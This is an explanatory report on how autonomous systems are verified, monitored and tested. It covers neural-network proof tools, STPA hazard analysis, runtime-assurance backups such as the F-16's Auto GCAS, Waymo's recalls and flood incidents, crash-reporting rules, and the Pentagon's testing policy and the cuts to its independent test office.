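Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. If an engineer knows which units output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm fixes a unit's state only when necessary. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about 10% of the units determined the rest.

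Most leading tools now calculate limits on the network's output and divide the problem when those limits are too loose. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output

max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. If she splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, one term is always zero in each half. The limit is then 1 in both halves, which proves the claim.

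Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of them settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes per question. In 2017, some of these questions took days to settle or were left unsettled. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
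|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof is possible depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is uneven, though, because some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and the organizers of the transformer test removed the easy cases. No tool in the competition proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and α,β-CROWN found small changes to the image that altered the result in 80% of cases.

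The image proofs are also much narrower than those about ACAS Xu. They typically show that a network gives the same label when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. They don't cover other photographs, such as one of a bus half-hidden by a tree. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could specify the right advice for whole ranges of situations, but they have no comparable description of everything that looks like a school bus. Large robot models are also many times the size of VGG-16.

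Proof tools can also have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the competition's organizers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months mostly with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Some researchers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, and the organizers hope to require this eventually. An engineer who relies on one of these tools for a safety claim should at least compare its answer with another tool's.

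### Looking for requirements nobody wrote

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to look for missing requirements, which tests and proofs based on the specification cannot reveal. Engineers and operators can begin the analysis on paper, before anyone writes code.

They first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured child, and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the machine, including software, remote staff and managers, with the commands and information that pass between them. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. For a car near a school bus, the analysis of the command "drive on" might include these entries:

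| How the command could be dangerous | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car waits for the bus on a railway crossing | Don't enter a crossing without room to leave it |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The car makes way for a fire engine while children are crossing | Staying stopped outranks making way |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car leaves while the arm is still folding | Wait until the arm is fully retracted |
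| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car starts to pass, then stops where children cross | Don't start to pass without room to finish |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each dangerous command might occur. For example, a remote assistant might mistake a school bus for an ordinary bus, which suggests that one person's answer should not override the car's detection of a stop arm. The same analysis of the Navy's drone boats could have led to a rule preventing a boat from entering autonomous mode while under tow.

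These examples are easy to write after the accidents. Before an accident, STPA's results depend on how well the analysts know the machine and how much they can imagine. STPA also gives no failure rates and won't find a rounding error in the code. The requirements it produces still need tests or proofs.

Evidence is mixed on whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds more faults than older methods. The usual alternatives are *fault tree analysis*, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which works forwards from the failure of each part. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published an experiment in which 21 students applied all three methods. The students identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA but needed more time. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and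 colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that the two gave similar results.

The most striking result for STPA comes from a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. According to Leveson, expert teams applied different methods to the design of a nuclear plant without knowing about an accident that had happened there, and only the STPA team identified how it could occur. This is a fairer test than counting requirements because it checks whether a method can find the cause of a real accident, but it is a single case, and Leveson invented STPA. A company that can afford both methods should probably use STPA for interactions between software and people, and FMEA for parts that break.

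## What limits the harm from faults that testing missed?

A machine can have a second, simpler controller that takes over before a fault does harm. If the backup also fails, the harm depends on how many machines have the fault and how quickly their operator restricts or repairs them. These safeguards can work without anyone knowing in advance what the fault is, but they all depend on a person or device noticing that something is wrong.

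### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Runtime assurance* means watching a complex controller in operation and switching to a simpler, trusted one before the machine crosses a safety limit. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed an influential version, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the normal work. It may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify.
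- The backup controller does much less, such as braking to a stop, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
- The monitor checks the machine's position, speed and surroundings many times a second.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover, no matter what the complex controller does before the next check. If a car is already about to hit a wall, it is too late. Engineers usually require a larger margin before the complex controller can take over again, because otherwise the machine may jerk back and forth between the two.

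If the backup, the monitor and the switch all work, the system stays within the limit however badly the complex controller performs. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on three small programs instead of one large one. ASTM International, a standards organisation, applied this idea to drones in its standard F3269 in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard also calls for a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses them.

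### Thirty metres to stop

Suppose a driverless car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. The brakes take effect half a second after the monitor detects an obstacle. The car then needs

- 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect
- 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to brake to a stop

The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is at least 30 metres away. It also needs a margin for sensor error. If the measured speed may be 0.5 metres per second too low and the measured distance 2 metres too long, this distance rises to about 34 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the distance becomes about 35 metres.

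A bigger margin causes more needless stops. On a bend, a parked van may be 35 metres straight ahead even though the car is about to steer past it, and a monitor that used only distance would brake every time. Engineers can make the monitor account for the car's planned path, but that makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

The backup also needs a safe action to take. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

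### Jets that pull themselves up

The best field evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter jets, where the pilot plays the role of the complex controller. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, flying a working jet into the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Older systems warned the pilot to pull up, which could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

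Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 rolled over and dived while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots and about as many aircraft. Counting saves takes some judgement when the pilot was conscious, because the pilot might have pulled up in time without the system.

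Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so the designers worried about unwanted interventions. They put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing crashes. Flight tests suggested that pilots almost always pull up at least a second and a half before the last possible moment, and the system waits until about then. Pilots can override it. They reported some unwanted activations after it entered service, but the Air Force doesn't appear to have published a rate, so outsiders can count the crashes it prevented but can't weigh them against the unwanted activations.

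The system can't prevent every loss. Pulling up does not help a jet without a working engine. In April 2017, an F-16 crashed in Maryland after maintenance workers left parts out of its engine control, and the pilot ejected. The system also stays inactive during landing, since every landing is a deliberate approach to the ground. In June 2020, an F-16 pilot in South Carolina hit an antenna short of the runway at night, damaged his landing gear and later died when his ejection seat failed.

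Auto GCAS works well partly because the problem it solves is unusually clear. The ground doesn't move, maps of it already exist, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A monitor for a driverless car has a harder task because it has to detect pedestrians, who can't be mapped in advance.

### When the monitor is wrong too

A monitor adds much less protection if it relies on the same sensor as the controller. Suppose a robot's controller gets into danger once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one danger in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of what caused the danger, the robot has an accident once in 10 million hours. But if 5% of the dangers arise because a camera fails to show an obstacle, and the monitor uses the same camera, the robot has an accident about once in 200,000 hours. The shared camera then accounts for almost all the remaining risk, as the shared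 cause did with the duplicate channels described earlier.

Uber's test car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which used separate sensors. Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequency and the car had no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash for the National Transportation Safety Board with 20 variations in how Elaine Herzberg moved. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but it suggests that a cruder system with separate sensors could have prevented a death that Uber's more sophisticated system did not.

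A monitor can also share a wrong assumption with the system it checks. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. A monitor that still assumes a dry road will act at 30 metres, as designed, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 21 mph. A second computer wouldn't help if it used the same braking figure. Engineers could instead measure the road's grip or assume the worst braking they expect, although assuming the worst would make the car brake unnecessarily early on dry days.

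### Releasing an update to a few machines first

When the safeguards inside the machine fail, the operator can still limit how many machines have the fault. In a *staged release*, the operator installs new software on a few machines, watches them, and then installs it on the rest. The operator can also first run the new software on a car without letting it steer, and compare its outputs with those of the old version. This carries little risk, but it doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had been steering.

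A small trial will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault causes one failure per million miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* trial miles is

1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

For 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day, this gives:

| Trial miles | Duration | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 days | 10% |
| 1 million | 50 days | 63% |
| 3 million | 150 days | 95% |

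If the company extends the update to 3,800 cars after five uneventful days, the fault will cause a failure about every 32 hours. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 miles would almost certainly show up in those five days, so even a small trial protects well against frequent faults.

Staging also gives engineers time to react before more failures occur. Suppose they need two days after the first failure to trace it to the update and withdraw the update. In that time, a trial fleet of 100 cars would drive 40,000 miles and have about a 4% chance of another failure. The full fleet would drive 1.5 million miles and have one or two more failures on average. The difference will be much larger if many cars meet the trigger at once, as in a storm.

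The trial miles also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. A July trial would have revealed little about the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, because most schools are closed then.

Waymo returned its cars to freeways in stages after the construction-zone recall. Freeway driving began again on 25 June, before every car had the new software, according to NHTSA's recall report. On 30 July, Waymo announced that freeway service would return first in Phoenix. It expected to resume service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). A few days in one city could have exposed a frequent fault, but three cars entered the closure near Burlingame more than three months later.

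The regulator itself then narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the California ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep collecting evidence while a person is there to intervene.

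### The cars that slowed down for a flood

Waymo's flooding recall shows the benefits and limits of narrowing a vehicle's operating domain. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car became stranded in floodwater in San Antonio. On 20 April, another empty Waymo car in the city reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

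Slowing down was a sensible start. At 40 mph on a wet road, with the braking assumed above, a car needs about 62 metres to stop, and the depth of water is hard to judge from that far away in heavy rain. At 15 mph, it needs only about 11 metres. If the car still couldn't tell whether the road was passable, it should have used the extra time to stop. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its report to NHTSA, so outsiders can't tell why the car didn't stop.

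That same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. The restrictions were an interim remedy that left the fault in the software. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

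Nine days later, during a storm in Atlanta, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Carscoops reports that Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather, but the rain fell so fast that the car was stuck before the service issued any alert. Because the restrictions relied on these alerts, they did not prevent the incident. A better rule for the car itself would have helped even without an alert.

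Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio, and it responded to the floodwater incidents by also halting service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It soon suspended service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September, after a pause of about five months. By then, it had made its cars' weather alerts respond faster and improved the software that detects floodwater and chooses a route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In October, Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither report identifies the new software as the final remedy NHTSA had requested, so the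 recall may still be incomplete.

The cars continued to have trouble with floods. On 18 November, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but it didn't suspend service until after 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five cars stopped in flooded streets. One stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

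These incidents don't prove that the software still had the recalled fault. The recall concerned cars that failed to stop on faster roads, but some of the San Francisco cars may have stopped as they should and then blocked the street. Stopping is safer than driving into a creek, but a fleet of stopped cars can hinder emergency crews, as it did during the power cut.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of more storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Parking the whole fleet before the rain is the most reliable of these restrictions because it doesn't depend on the cars recognising water. It also leaves people without a service they may need, and some will drive or take a taxi instead. Human drivers have more injury crashes than Waymo in ordinary conditions, but nobody has published a comparison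 for flooded streets.

### What companies have to report

Operators can fix only the faults they know about, and regulators often depend on operators to report them. In the United States, the main federal reporting requirement for driverless cars is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The table shows the order's requirements as NHTSA amended them in June 2025, along with two other federal rules.

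| Rule | What a company or operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, serious crashes | Crashes involving, for example, a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or a pedestrian | 5 days |
| Standing General Order, other crashes | Crashes causing more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly |
| Recall regulation | A defect that the company has decided is a safety risk | 5 working days |
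| Federal Aviation Administration rule for small drones | A serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other property | 10 days |

The federal Standing General Order requires companies to report many minor crashes of driverless cars. A Los Angeles Times analysis of the federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars injured nobody. But the order doesn't require companies to report failures without a crash, such as those around school buses and closed freeway lanes. School cameras, police citations and passengers' videos revealed many of Waymo's failures.

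Recall reports can describe such failures, but only after the company or the regulator has decided there is a safety defect. They may also come after the repair. Waymo filed a recall on 19 November 2026 over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand, after one car followed an officer's directions, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times.

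California has filled part of the gap. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. But an officer has to see the violation, and many serious mistakes aren't violations that an officer could cite.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their crash reports confidential, including the description of what happened and the software version. Without the version, an outside researcher can't easily tell whether a group of similar crashes began with an update.

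Pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A driverless car has no driver to report a near miss, but it records far more data than a pilot remembers. A rule could require companies to report certain events from those records, such as every time a car enters a closed lane or a remote assistant has to move it out of the way. Companies would have to search for these events, and those that searched most thoroughly might look the least safe because they would report more of them.

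### Is a fast repair worth the risk?

Remote updates can repair every machine in a fleet within days, but they can spread a new fault just as quickly. In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to nearly 12,000 cars, and within hours some owners reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. A break in communication between two chips in the car had caused the software to misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Tesla turned off automatic emergency braking on some cars and returned others to the old version, then sent out a corrected version, which almost all the cars had within a week.

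A rough calculation favours speed when the old fault is still causing harm. Suppose 3,800 cars drive 760,000 miles a day with a fault that causes one failure per million miles. Testing the repair for another week costs about five failures. Suppose also that one repair in 50 introduces a fault ten times as frequent, which engineers take two days to notice and withdraw. Releasing the repair at once then adds an average of

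0.02 × 10 × 1.52 ≈ 0.3 failures

where 1.52 is the number of miles, in millions, that the fleet drives in two days.

The answer can change if the new fault is much more severe than the old one, or if a single trigger could make thousands of cars fail before anyone withdraws the update. A wrong diagnosis may also lead the operator to lift its restrictions too soon, as Waymo may have done on the freeways.

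Restricting the fleet first gives engineers time to test a repair and release it in stages. If the cars avoid the conditions that trigger the fault, a week of testing means fewer rides but no injuries from that fault. This works only if the restriction covers all the triggering conditions, and Waymo's first flood restrictions did not.

Some machines are too important to switch off while they wait for a repair, but their users may still be able to avoid triggering the fault. Users of the Patriot battery at Dhahran, for example, could have done so by restarting its computer regularly.

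## How do armed forces test autonomous systems, and how independent is the testing?

Armed forces usually test an autonomous system in two stages. Engineers check whether it works as designed, and then soldiers, sailors or aircrew try it in realistic conditions. In the United States, a Pentagon office outside the Army, Navy and Air Force reviews the second stage for the most important programmes. Between May 2025 and January 2026, that office lost nearly two thirds of its authorised civilian posts.

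### What makes weapons harder to test

An enemy can change the conditions a weapon faces after it has been tested. A drone may complete hundreds of test flights without losing its radio link, but if an enemy brings a new jammer to the next battle, the drone may lose the link on most flights. The test results would then no longer predict how reliable the link is in combat.

Testers also have few weapons to use up. Crews can fly a reusable drone many times, but a missile or a drone that explodes on its target can be used only once. If an army can spare 20 missiles and all 20 work, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such missiles would fail.

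Peacetime supplies little other evidence, because a missile battery may spend years in storage and training before it meets an enemy.

A single failure can also do more damage in a military system than in a robotaxi. Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, and a mistaken attack during a crisis could start a war. Armed forces therefore can't rely on learning from early failures in service the way robotaxi companies partly do.

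### From the engineers to the soldiers

*Developmental testing* checks whether a system works as designed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that contractors and government engineers do this mostly before production begins, so they can still improve the design. *Operational testing* checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The government runs it before full-rate production, traditionally with some of the first units off the production line.

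Suppose a drone's specification requires it to fly for 30 minutes at 40°C. In a developmental test, engineers can check this in a heated chamber. In an operational test, soldiers may leave the drone in full sun for three hours before take-off, carry only two of its eleven batteries up a hill, and launch it with dust on the lens. The drone can pass the first test and fail the second with the same software.

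Traditional operational testing happens after the manufacturer has settled most of the design, so a missing requirement is expensive to correct. GAO recommends that testers take part from the start of a programme and that developmental and operational testing overlap.

### What an autonomous weapon has to pass

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines such weapons much as Scharre does, by their ability to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Before the military fields such a weapon, the directive requires:

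- thorough verification and validation of its hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests
- evidence that it works as expected against adaptive opponents who use realistic countermeasures
- a design that keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator
- controls that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force

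The directive also requires engineers to retest the software whenever the system changes after its first operational tests, to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If the change gives the weapon a new way of operating, they have to test that as well.

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden missile attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but the exemption means the kind of weapon with the best-documented fatal errors gets less scrutiny from senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

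The directive asks for weapons robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no numerical standard. Each programme still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and how many tests are needed to show that a weapon meets it. People also disagree about which weapons count, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

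The 2023 text may no longer be current. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as an instruction to speed up the development, purchase and use of AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story carried by Formosa Deportiva. That deadline fell in early September.

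The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. The new version foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a person only monitors the system, though, testers will have to find out whether that person notices a mistake in time to stop it.

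### Test data the developers never see

The Pentagon's operational test office issued separate rules for systems with learned components in December 2024. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides their data into four sets:

| Data | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Checking learning and adjusting the training process | Yes |
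| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluating the model in realistic operations | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three sets. It must cover both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, and grow over time.

Keeping test images secret from developers makes the scores more reliable. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a target recogniser on the same 200 test images. Each version has a true accuracy of 90%, but they make mistakes on different images. The best of the 20 will probably score about 94% by luck. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they will overstate its accuracy without being dishonest. On 200 images they have never used, it should score about 90%.

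Hiding the test images offers less protection if testers keep reporting results from the same ones, because developers can use each score to guide the next version. This is a good reason to keep adding images to the independent set, as the manual requires. Keeping the images hidden also doesn't make up for conditions, such as snow, that nobody thought to include.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model inside the complete weapon, with the people who will operate it, and to consider what would happen if the model made an error. They must allow for any loss of performance when engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer. Their measurements include how often the system performs tasks nobody intended.

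However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It covers a camera system trained on labelled pictures of tanks, but not a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error, or a language model that plans a mission. The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing still apply to those systems, but their testers lack the manual's detailed procedures. This gap is serious because the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to help commanders choose targets.

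### Requirements too vague to test

The Pentagon published guidance for the earlier, developmental stage of testing in September 2025. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and can also be too broad or too narrow.

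A requirement can be too vague to test. Testers cannot check that a drone will "avoid civilians where possible" until someone decides what it should do when it is 70% sure that a figure is a soldier. If each tester makes a different assumption, one may pass the drone and another fail it. A requirement can also be too narrow. "Stop within 10 metres of a person standing upright" is easy to test, but a drone could meet it and still hit someone lying down.

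The guidebook also identifies test coverage as a problem. If testers can't inspect how a weapon's software works, they don't know how it will perform in situations they haven't tried. At ten flights a day, they would need more than four years to test every combination of six conditions, such as light, wind and jamming, at five levels each. The guidebook therefore recommends heavy use of simulation and automated searches for the limits of a system's abilities.

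The guidebook also includes *failure path testing*, in which engineers deliberately cause a problem, such as a sensor fault or a lost link, and observe how the system responds. For instance, sending a drone boat the wrong command while it was under tow might have revealed the danger before the Navy's accident in June 2025. Such tests are inexpensive, but someone has to think of the possible failure first.

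The Pentagon's guidance also lists runtime assurance, formal proof and System-Theoretic Process Analysis among its methods, which makes it close to what civilian engineers recommend. But GAO says programmes generally don't have to follow test guidance, though they must follow policies.

The closest British document is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for its proper use. It calls for teams to gather evidence of safety and reliability throughout a system's life, but focuses more on responsibilities and risk management than on test procedures. It does not create an equivalent of the American operational test director, who reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

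### The office that checks the tests

Each American military service has its own operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies are separate from the offices that buy weapons, but both ultimately answer to the same service leaders, who may want a new weapon quickly. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as a check from outside the services. The director approves operational test plans for major programs, judges whether the tests were adequate and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

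On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended the office's contractor support.

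GAO examined the effects in a second report with the same main title, *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), published on 30 June. Its figures show where the civilian posts went:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
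| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126, perhaps because they leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. The cyber team is almost back to its earlier size, but the land warfare team, which would normally deal with Army drones and ground robots, has about a quarter of its earlier posts.

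The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Not all of the drop resulted from the cuts. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

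The gap is largest for rapid prototyping. The Pentagon's *middle tier of acquisition* speeds up purchasing by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and the law does not explicitly require it to oversee them. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. This may matter more for new drones and autonomy software, which seem well suited to rapid prototyping, than for a new aircraft carrier.

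Staff also told GAO they had taken on programmes outside their expertise. Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can cut a drone's link. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate for policy and emerging technologies. The office issued the AI manual, so the procedures it promised for reinforcement learning and generative AI may now take longer to arrive.

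### Is independent testing a duplicate?

Hegseth wrote in his memo that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that hindered rapid deployment. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025, he told an audience at the National War College that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, buying an imperfect weapon sooner may be safer for soldiers than making them fight without it.

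In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. In that time, an enemy could replace the jammers it uses against drones several times. In December 2025, GAO found that test policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending largely left out practices that help companies develop products quickly, such as repeated testing and early feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

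But GAO's evidence gives little support for cutting testers to speed up programmes. GAO traces many delays to optimistic plans made years earlier, though programmes often blame them on problems that testing uncovers. Skipping tests would leave those problems unfixed. GAO also wants testers to start sooner, which will be harder for an office with fewer people.

Legislators have criticised the cuts more harshly. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called them "reckless and damaging". In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of the House and Senate armed services committees quoted a former Trump official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of the testing office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by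 31 July, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which weapons performed badly.

Whether the office is redundant depends on how many problems it finds that the services would miss. If, for example, a service's own testers overlook 20% of a weapon's serious shortcomings and the independent office catches half of those, closing the office would double the number that reach soldiers. If the office caught only what the services had already found, closing it would save money without letting more shortcomings through. According to the legislators, the Pentagon had provided no justification for the reorganisation by May 2026. A report Congress had requested on the reorganisation's effects was also overdue by then.

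GAO's warning about weapons with undocumented shortcomings comes largely from the office's own staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in preserving it. GAO did confirm the staffing figures and the interruption to test data, and found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Nobody has publicly traced a failure in the field to the cuts to the test office. According to Military Times, GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case. The Navy's two drone-boat accidents happened within two months of Hegseth's memo, but the published accounts don't attribute them to reduced oversight. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts are safe, because many affected weapons have not seen combat and a smaller office will write fewer reports that could connect a later failure to a missed test.

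There is a stronger case for having some independent check than for returning the office to its exact former size. A second group of testers helps most when it isn't under the same pressures as the first, just as a backup sensor helps most when it doesn't share the main sensor's weaknesses. Congress took a similar view in the defence act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

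### Ten days in the Mojave

The US Army held an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tried more than 90 technologies and concepts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026). An American regiment played the enemy and could act freely, which a British brigadier said made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

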